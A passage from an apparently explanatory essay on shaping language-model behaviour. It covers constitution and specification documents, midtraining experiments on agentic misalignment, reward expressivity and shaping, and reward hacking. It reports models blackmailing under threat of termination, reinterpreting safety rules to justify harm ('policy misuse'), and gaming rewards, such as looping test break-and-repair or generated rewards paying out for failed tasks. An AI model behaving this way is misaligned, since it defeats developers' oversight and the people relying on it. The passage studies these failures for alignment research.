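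They made the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and make it better.
5. Generate a response, using a temporary instruction that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude rewrite the response with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

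The researchers left out some steps to find out which mattered. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the error bars of the full pipeline. Without step 6, it was 19%, barely better than the untrained model's 22%. Conversations about dilemmas therefore did little to reduce misalignment by themselves, even when the temporary instruction pointed the response towards the constitution.

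Kutasov and colleagues think the dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The ablation is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because a rewrite can change the advice as well as the reasons for it. The earlier comparison isolates that effect better, since the assistant refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own models and tests, and the researchers warn that these tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

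### Documents before examples

A written description can also come earlier in training, in generated documents that resemble pretraining text, a method called synthetic document training. Kutasov and colleagues compared documents about Claude's constitution with the same material rewritten as questions and answers, and found that the documents taught the model the constitution's contents better. The researchers suggest that a model acquires most of its knowledge from text of this kind, whereas conversations mainly teach it how to use that knowledge.

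Training on a large collection of documents that emphasised stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A story's narrator can explain why a character acts as it does, which a record of actions leaves out.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents to control what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents that gave different reasons for the same preference for certain cheeses. The reason was valuing affordable things in one set of documents and valuing American culture in the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed the preference through examples such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

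The cheese conversations were consistent with either value, or with a simple taste in cheese. After training, the first model preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents had determined how each model generalised from the same examples.

Another explanation is that the documents taught each value directly and the cheese conversations added nothing. Li and colleagues found that documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and measured the combined effect. Let $T_{dc}$ be the strength of the value, with $d = 1$ if the model read the documents and $c = 1$ if it saw the cheese conversations. They calculated

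$$I = (T_{11} - T_{10}) - (T_{01} - T_{00}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the cheese conversations on a model already trained on the documents, and the second is their effect on a model that wasn't. If the documents change what the model learns from the examples, $I$ should be positive.

Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed a strong effect for the American value ($I = 0.160$) but none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse. They trained only one run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the materials, but the mixed results suggest that the effect in the cheese demonstration does not carry over reliably to other models.

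Li and colleagues' larger experiment used the agentic misalignment tests. They wrote a specification that explains, among other things, why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model shouldn't cling to its own continued existence. Two models read documents about it and then trained on ordinary one-turn conversations that followed it. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the conversations alone, including written reasoning in the responses. The average misalignment rates were:

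| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

More examples can sometimes do the same job. Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many examples to match the combined method without documents. On Qwen3-32B, examples with reasoning eventually brought misalignment close to zero too, so in that case the documents mainly saved data. (Kutasov and two of his co-authors on the Anthropic study also worked on this one, so the two are not fully independent.)

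Li and colleagues did not report that their method made the model worse at answering difficult science questions. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the Qwen3-32B checkpoints on GPQA Diamond, a set of such questions. The original model scored about 70%, the model trained on examples alone 46.0%, and the model trained on the documents first 56.6%. They attribute the loss to training on responses written by a different model, Claude. To reduce it, they mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions into the training data from the start of fine-tuning. In their own version without the document stage, this brought the score to 68.7% and kept the misalignment rate at 4.0%.

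### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

Developers who write a specification have to decide how much of it should be rules and how much explanation. Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules. The second explained the values behind each rule. The third split each rule into many narrower ones and was about as long as the second. The models received the same amount of training on each.

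Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the bare rules. They also reduced what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| More detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

Explanations did better than detail on this measure, by a wide margin on one model and a narrow margin on the other. This gives some support to Anthropic's case against relying on unexplained rules. It gives no reason to leave rules out, because every version contained the same five. The test covers only two models and one family of scenarios, and a rule that forbids a specific irreversible action may need detail more than justification.

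### Two per cent of conflicting examples

In the successful experiments, the examples agreed with the documents, or at least did not contradict them. Large fine-tuning datasets are rarely so consistent, as the stray stories in Tülu 3's data showed. Baines and colleagues designed a test of what happens when some examples contradict the documents.

The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading crews to sea voyages. One group of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which requires a crew to have enough skill for the voyage, fewer than three voyages that week and any speciality the voyage requires. Among qualified crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year has priority, with further rules for ties. The charter never mentions price. Another group of documents described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

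The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one kind of document or the other. After general instruction training, both copies received the same 8,192 example assignments. In every example, the crew that the charter selects was also the cheapest, so either motive would lead the clerk to the right answer. In tests where the two motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, models trained on different documents generalised differently from the same examples.

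The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk went against the motive in the documents. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. In the reverse test, the profit model's choice of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

These examples provided more evidence than their 2% share suggests, because the other 98% fit both motives equally well. Every example that distinguished between the motives therefore favoured the one that the documents opposed. Some shift towards that motive is to be expected, but it is surprising that 164 short examples outweighed 190 million tokens of text. Both motives also weakened when the examples were split, with 10% favouring the charter and another 10% favouring profit.

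Asking the model about its motives did not reveal the fall from 90% to 13%. In ordinary conversation, the charter models trained with and without the conflicting examples knew the charter equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the agentic misalignment experiment of Li and colleagues with conflicting examples. On Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2% of the examples with ones that opposed the specification raised misalignment from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents. Without the documents, the rate rose from 44% to 65%. The documents kept the rate lower with and without the conflicting examples, but they did not make the increase smaller. The model without documents had little room to get worse, as the original model's rate was 67%. At 20% conflicting examples, the model with documents also returned to 67%.

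### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers hope that documents will cover situations missing from the examples. To test this, Baines and colleagues trained models on examples in which the charter conflicted with profit and the clerk always followed the charter. The documents described all seven of the charter's clauses, but only five ever affected the clerk's choice in the examples.

On the five demonstrated clauses, the models reached full compliance with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The documents included worked cases of clerks applying these two clauses. When the researchers replaced those cases with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank. Part of the gain therefore came from examples inside the documents rather than from description.

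They also tested models on an invented programming language, "Python 4". Documents described eight unusual rules, but the fine-tuning examples used only four of them. In the largest model, use of the other four fell from 74.6% before fine-tuning to 49.6% after 1,024 examples. In the smallest, it fell from 47.7% to 9.2%. One possible reason is that training on many programs that never use a feature teaches the model not to use it.

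This is consistent with the gains Kutasov and colleagues measured. A rise from 19% to 53% is useful if the alternative is no coverage, but it would not be enough for a rule that a system must never break.

### Does the benefit survive reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning usually comes after training on documents and examples, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it preserves what the model learned from them. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one trained without constitutional documents and three with them, then trained all four by reinforcement learning in environments that target harmless behaviour. The version without documents also became better behaved, but the other three kept their advantage.

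Baines and colleagues found a much weaker effect. They used a version of Gemma 4 and the assignments on which charter and profit agree. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents produced a 34% uplift in charter-following. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the uplift was only 8%, and models with and without the charter documents usually chose the cheapest crew. When the models reasoned before answering, reinforcement learning reduced the uplift slightly. The charter model often cited the charter in its reasoning, sometimes word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

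OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similar result. Researchers trained a model roughly the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing fictional AI systems that choose to behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about systems that choose to behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions close to their content. In more realistic conversations, the first two models scored similarly on most tests, and on agentic tasks the average scores of all three models did not differ significantly.

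The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

- **What the reward favoured.** Anthropic's environments targeted harmless behaviour, which is also what the constitution asks for. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers and included no safety training. In the trading experiment, the reward fitted the charter and profit equally well.
- **The competing habit.** Choosing the lowest price takes one comparison, while the charter requires several checks in order. The model without charter documents also learned to choose the cheapest crew, so reinforcement learning may simply have found the easier method first.
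- **The documents.** Anthropic's texts discuss the constitution of the model they train. OpenAI's describe fictional systems, and the trading documents describe clerks in an invented world, which a model may be less ready to apply to itself.
- **The tests.** Anthropic measured behaviour such as blackmail, whereas the trading test used the same kind of task as the reinforcement learning.

No team has varied these differences one at a time. The difference in reward looks most important, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents and the other two did not. If so, the results are compatible, because the documents' effects last when later training supports them and fade when it has no bearing on them or favours something else. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and do not claim that these would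 stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

Later supervised training can also erode the effect, even when the training data is harmless. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two of Li and colleagues' models on generic examples unrelated to the specification. At the worst point, the model trained on examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement on the misalignment tests, while the model trained on the documents before the examples had lost 39%. This was a single run, but it suggests that documents can slow the loss without preventing it.

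### Does a written rule settle how to apply it?

In these experiments, a finite set of examples fitted more than one rule. According to a well-known philosophical argument, this is always true. The argument goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke described it as the argument that struck him in reading Wittgenstein. Scholars therefore still dispute whether Wittgenstein held it.

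Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that the right answer, given how they have always used the word "plus", is 5. Perhaps they meant a different function all along, which Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quus. More sums would rule out this version of quus, but not one that departs from addition at a higher number. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what in the person's past use of "plus" makes it mean addition.

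If the person states the rule they were following, such as "count the two groups together", the sceptic can ask the same question about "count" and "together". Explaining those words only adds more words to question. Wittgenstein argues in section 201 of the *Investigations* that if following a rule always required an interpretation, any action could agree with the rule on some interpretation.

For the coding agent, a specification might include the rule "do not change the tests to make them pass". It is unclear whether that covers a data file that the tests read, or a setting that makes the test program skip slow cases. The developers can add a sentence about data files, but that sentence will also have unclear cases. Policy misuse is a real example of the same problem, in which models had the rule but interpreted it in a way that permitted what it was meant to forbid.

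The main reply is that people learn rules through examples, correction and habit, not by interpretation alone, in a community whose members largely agree on what counts as going on in the same way. Someone who answered 5 to 68 + 57 would be corrected, and this continuing practice makes 125 the right answer. Kripke's own solution is of this kind. If it is right, a written rule works because it relies on an existing shared practice.

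Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the argument to language models and doubt that this reply helps much, because a speaker remains subject to correction while a model under test faces a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They add that a practice can determine which answer is correct without explaining what ability produces it. In their experiments on addition, models were almost always right on numbers as long as those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The remedies they tried often extended the range without removing the collapse. The collapse doesn't show that the models had learned a rival rule such as quus, since people also make mistakes in very long sums. A person's accuracy would probably decline more gradually, though.

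The sceptic's argument is about what justifies continuing from examples in one way rather than another, and is not a prediction that a network will continue strangely. A network's architecture and earlier training influence how it continues. During pretraining, it learns how people use words such as "fair" and "affordable", and documents can draw on that knowledge. This may be why a text about affordability changed a model's choices in art and transport, which the cheese conversations never mentioned.

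Written explanations can therefore change which rule a model learns from its examples, often with little extra work, but developers still need examples that tell the plausible rules apart. If they care whether a model is following the charter or saving money, they need to include cases where the two conflict. When Baines and colleagues did this for five clauses, the models followed those clauses fully even without the documents. Text is most useful for cases that developers could not foresee or demonstrate, but nobody has yet corrected how the model interprets the text in those cases.

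## How does a reward signal specify behaviour, and what can it not express?

Demonstrations and documents give a model text to learn from, whereas a reward gives it only a number for something it has already done. Developers who use a reward don't need to know how to perform the task, but they need to score better behaviour higher than worse behaviour. For some goals, no reward function of the usual form can do this.

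### How a score changes the policy

Developers usually train language models on rewards with *policy-gradient* methods. The model samples responses, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each adjustment follows an estimate of the gradient of expected reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

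The term $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The score $r(x,y)$ minus a baseline $b(x)$, typically the average score for that prompt, sets the size of the change. If the response scored below the baseline, the change makes it less likely.

The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward for a prompt, $\sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(y\mid x)$. Because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, this equals the average of $r\,\nabla \log P$ over the model's own samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change this average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to 0.

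Suppose the coding agent tries to fix the same bug eight times and passes the tests twice. The average score is 0.25, so each passing session gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. In this simple version, the weight applies to every token in the session. If a passing session included 40 pointless commands, training reinforces those too, and it takes many more samples to show that they made no difference. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that bug.

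Apart from the weights, this is the gradient for supervised fine-tuning, with the model's own attempts as the examples.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. This idea is called the *reward hypothesis*, and whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal.

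If a goal is just one desired policy, the hypothesis is easy to satisfy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a suitable reward for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is +1 for that action and −1 for any other. This is little help in practice, because writing down that reward requires already knowing the right action in every state.

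In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied whether a designer can use rewards to convey richer goals to a learner. The goal might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They considered only *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. For each kind of goal, they found examples that no such reward can express.

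### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose an agent alternates between two states, A and B, regardless of what it does. In each state it can take action 1 or action 2, and the designer doesn't mind which it takes as long as it takes the same one in both. For example, the agent might format two files with tabs or spaces, where only a mixture would be wrong.

Let $J_{ij}$ be the return, starting from A, of the policy that takes action $i$ in A and action $j$ in B. The agent is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in B at the steps between, so

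$$J_{ij} = \frac{r(A,i) + \gamma\, r(B,j)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Adding the returns of the two consistent policies gives the same total as adding those of the two mixed ones, because each of the four rewards appears once on either side:

$$J_{11} + J_{22} = J_{12} + J_{21}.$$

If both consistent policies are optimal, with return $J^{\star}$, the left side is $2J^{\star}$. Neither mixed policy can have a return above $J^{\star}$, so both must have a return of exactly $J^{\star}$. Any reward that makes both consistent policies optimal therefore makes the mixed policies optimal too.

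Abel and colleagues used a version of this task in which the agent must take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns one task into the other. They also showed that changing the dynamics or the discount factor doesn't help.

The designer can avoid the problem by rewarding tabs in both files. This makes the formatting consistent, but it forces the designer to make a choice that didn't matter.

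Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under almost every condition they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward for a given finite environment, or reports that none exists, in a reasonable amount of computing time. But some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments separately, even though no single reward expresses them in all of those environments.

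### What memory repairs

The formatting task becomes easy if the state in B records what the agent did in A. The designer can then give a reward of 1 when the second action matches the first and 0 when it doesn't.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a goal has a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and allow the discount factor to depend on the step. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions:

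- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

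The formatting task violates the last condition. If the first file uses tabs, tabs are better than spaces in the second, but if the first uses spaces, spaces are better. No discount factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

The other four conditions are the standard ones for expected utility. They guarantee a utility $u(h)$ for every history $h$, so the designer can reward each step with the change in utility it brings. Bowling and colleagues note that calculating this reward may require a complete memory of the history, which a real agent or observer may not have.

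A language model's state is the text so far, so a reward can depend on whether the model is consistent within a response or a coding session. But if the grader scores each session separately, the reward cannot express "choose either convention, but use the same one with every customer".

Memory also lets a designer express some kinds of caution. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of preferring a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that Markov rewards cannot express the usual forms of risk aversion, which transform the total return. But if the state includes a running total of the original rewards, the designer can instead give a single final reward equal to the square root of that total. The reliable option is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66 on average.

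### What needs a richer objective

Memory doesn't help if the designer cares about the balance between several expected totals. Suppose a system can serve only one of two users, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller of their chances of being served. Always choosing the first user scores 0, as does always choosing the second, while tossing a coin scores one half. The designer's preference for the coin toss violates independence, and no reward can express it, because the expected reward of tossing a coin is the average of the expected rewards of the other two policies and so cannot be higher than both.

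Skalse and Abate prove that if a designer combines several rewards into one ranking of policies, a single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if it orders policies by a weighted sum of the original rewards. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express goals such as maximising the lowest score, putting safety strictly before speed, or maximising speed once safety reaches a threshold. Developers can still pursue these goals with algorithms that keep the rewards separate. To enforce a safety threshold, for example, the algorithm can raise the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training whenever average safety falls below the threshold.

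They also describe goals that concern what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action, not on what else the agent could have done. A designer who wants every change the coding agent makes to be reversible would have to reward some visible sign of reversibility, such as an up-to-date backup.

These results assume that a reward must rank every pair of policies correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate defend this demanding standard on the grounds that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. Because the standard is so demanding, the results are less alarming for a developer who needs only one good policy and can find it.

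A reward function also cannot express incomplete preferences, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A designer may have no view on how to trade one value against another, but because the reward is a single number, it implies an exchange rate between them even if nobody chose one.

### Bonuses that help learning without changing the task

Abel and colleagues distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task. A reward of 1 for passing all the tests may define the coding task well enough, but an agent that never passes gets no guidance from it. Designers therefore add bonuses for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. But a bonus can change which policy is best.

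Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and pays the following bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem states that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses over a run of $T$ steps:

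$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. (In an endless task with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, the final term shrinks to 0 by itself.) The agent's behaviour cannot affect $\Phi(s_0)$, so the bonus changes every policy's return from that starting state by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

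Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. Suppose the designer gives the coding agent a bonus of 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass, but subtracts nothing when a passing test breaks. With $\gamma = 1$ and 200 actions, the agent can break and repair one test 100 times for a total reward of 10, compared with 1 for finishing the job. With a potential of 0.1 per passing test, each break would subtract 0.1, so the loop would add nothing to the total.

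In a well-known experiment with a simulated bicycle, the designers rewarded a learning agent for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

Potential shaping helps only if the training method gives separate credit to individual steps. If the method gives a whole session a single weight, the bonuses add up to the same constant for every attempt at the same bug, and subtracting the baseline removes that constant.

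### Where the number comes from

The oldest source of reward is a function written by hand. For a walking robot, it might add points for speed and subtract points for energy use and falling. Such a function is fast and readable, but whoever writes it has to find a measurable quantity for everything that matters and choose how much weight to give each one.

Developers can instead learn a reward from people's judgements. A person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and the developers fit a network, the *reward model*, to many such choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

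$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers $y_1$, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

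Christiano and colleagues made this approach prominent in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In one experiment, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define using joint angles and speeds. A person compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, trained the robot on the model's scores, and showed the person new clips as the robot improved. After about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright.

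A single score hides disagreement between people. If half of them strongly prefer a short answer and half strongly prefer a long one, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' scores is 0, the same as if nobody had a preference.

The third source is an automatic check, such as the test scripts for the coding agent. A check is easy to repeat and applies the same standard each time, but it covers only what its author thought to check, and a pass-or-fail result gives little information about failed attempts. If an agent solves a bug once in 1,000 tries, fewer than 1% of batches of eight attempts will contain a success, and the others will produce no update. Training on demonstrations beforehand helps by making the first successes more common.

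A developer can add these sources together, but must then choose weights for them, with the limits that Skalse and Abate describe.

### Keeping the model close to where it started

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model that entered reinforcement learning. Call that reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

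The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's responses. It is 0 if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^{\star}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and substitute this into the objective. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

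$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\star}).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^{\star}$.

Suppose the reference model writes a good fix 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a good fix and 0 otherwise. The best policy then writes a good fix 2.7% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

The reference model is therefore part of the specification. If two responses earn the same reward, the best policy keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model. A habit picked up by accident during fine-tuning, such as answering formal requests in code, persists wherever the reward does not depend on it. A response that the reference model would never give stays impossible, however high its reward.

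Because the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, developers can substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the policy directly to people's choices, without training a separate reward model. This method is called *direct preference optimisation*.

### How experts write rewards

People mostly write reward functions by trial and error. They train a policy, look at what it does, change the reward and start again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight of them described how they had designed their rewards, and in all eight cases they had tuned the rewards by hand in this way. Only one of the ten fully specified the reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and length of a time step.

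Computational experiments in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) showed that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with them and badly with others. The researchers saw the same overfitting when they watched experts design rewards for a small simulated world.

They also found that the experts tended to reward each situation according to how good it was, which is a mistake because the agent maximises the total reward over time. Suppose a creature has to walk between food and water, and its designer gives it a reward of 1 for each step when it is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. This ranking is sensible. But if a 20-step round trip includes 5 fed steps, 5 steps when the creature is only hungry, and 10 when it is both hungry and thirsty, the total reward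 is −2.5. Staying beside the water for the same 20 steps gives a total of 10, so the best policy under this reward is to stay there and never eat.

Designers can catch such errors by asking people to rank whole trajectories and comparing their ranking with the one that the reward implies. In the example, anyone who compared the two totals would notice the problem. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well the two rankings agree, but warns that it could mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

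### Language models as reward writers

Several systems use a language model to write reward code from an instruction and then revise it. One is Eureka, whose reward led a humanoid to throw its package. Eureka bases its revisions on training statistics, while the agent built by Lee and colleagues also uses video. In that agent, GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes four or eight candidate rewards per round. The agent trains a policy on each candidate. GPT-5 then uses recordings of the policies to score every subtask, and rewrites the best candidate to address the failures in them.

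On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, both systems beat the human-written rewards supplied with the benchmark, though only the newer one learned to plug in a charger. On the four humanoid tasks, the human-written rewards mostly failed. Expert-written rewards are therefore a weak standard to beat, at least on tasks with many stages.

Generated rewards fail often too. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted failures on 20 dexterous object-handling tasks. It found that 21.2% of Eureka's rewards gave no useful learning signal, and another 10.4% gave the robot high reward even though it failed the task, a form of reward hacking. The figures for URDP, a newer system, were 12.6% and 4.7%. These counts come from a paper presenting a rival method, so an independent count would be useful.

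Style is particularly hard to capture in a reward. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, because the reward measures forward motion. Their system records every reward it has tried and the resulting behaviour, so the language model can return to an earlier version when a change makes things worse. Across seven tasks, a video model gave the behaviour an average score of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. People preferred the new system's behaviour in only 51–63% of comparisons, a smaller advantage than the ratings suggest.

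The ratings also conflicted with direct measurements. When the task was to make a simulated four-legged "ant" move sideways like a crab, one earlier method scored 65.2% for foot-contact accuracy but was rated only 2.72 for matching the request. The new system had a lower contact accuracy of 47.7% but a higher rating of 4.44. Someone still has to decide which measure reflects the instruction.

Another approach changes the form of the reward. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one reward for choosing subtasks and another for carrying them out. The first can depend on the previous subtask, so it can express an order such as "inspect the room before moving anything". The second can depend on the current subtask, so the same movement can be good during one subtask and bad during another. They prove that this pair can express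 more than a single reward on states and actions, because the pair can depend on a little more of the agent's history and plan.

In all these systems, the developer still starts with a written instruction. The language model interprets it and turns it into numbers, and the policy learns from those numbers without access to the text.

### Does a policy trained on reward want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained to maximise reward need not have reward as its goal. His argument starts from the policy-gradient formula, where the reward appears only as a weight on a change to the parameters. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it anywhere. If it passes the tests because it looks for the cause of the bug, the update strengthens whatever computation led it to do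 so. In Turner's view, reward shapes the computations the network learns, but does not describe what the finished network values.

He defines the opposite case, a "reward optimizer", as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The coding agent would fit this definition if it preferred a recorded pass with the bug still there to a fixed bug with no recorded pass. An agent can fit the definition even if nothing inside it explicitly represents reward. High scores in training don't show which choice the agent would make.

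A later note by Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment. This limit is important because some agents predict the reward of each possible plan and carry out the plan with the highest prediction, so they aim at predicted reward by design. A discussion post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports a broader objection by the writer Gwern Branwen, that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

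Part of this dispute is about words, because "target" can mean what the training algorithm increases or what the trained network pursues. With the two meanings separated, Turner's argument shows that training a network on reward does not automatically make it pursue reward, though it still might come to do so. A language model's training data includes text about graders and test scripts, and the model can predict what a grader is likely to check. If reasoning about the grader leads to higher scores, the same update will strengthen that habit too.

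## Why do systems earn high reward without doing what was wanted?

Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, including behaviour developers never imagined when they chose the reward. They usually have to train on a proxy reward, such as the share of tests a bug fix passes, because nobody can compute how good the fix is. The proxy may match the true reward on every attempt the developers inspect and still differ on one the system finds later.

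### Two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

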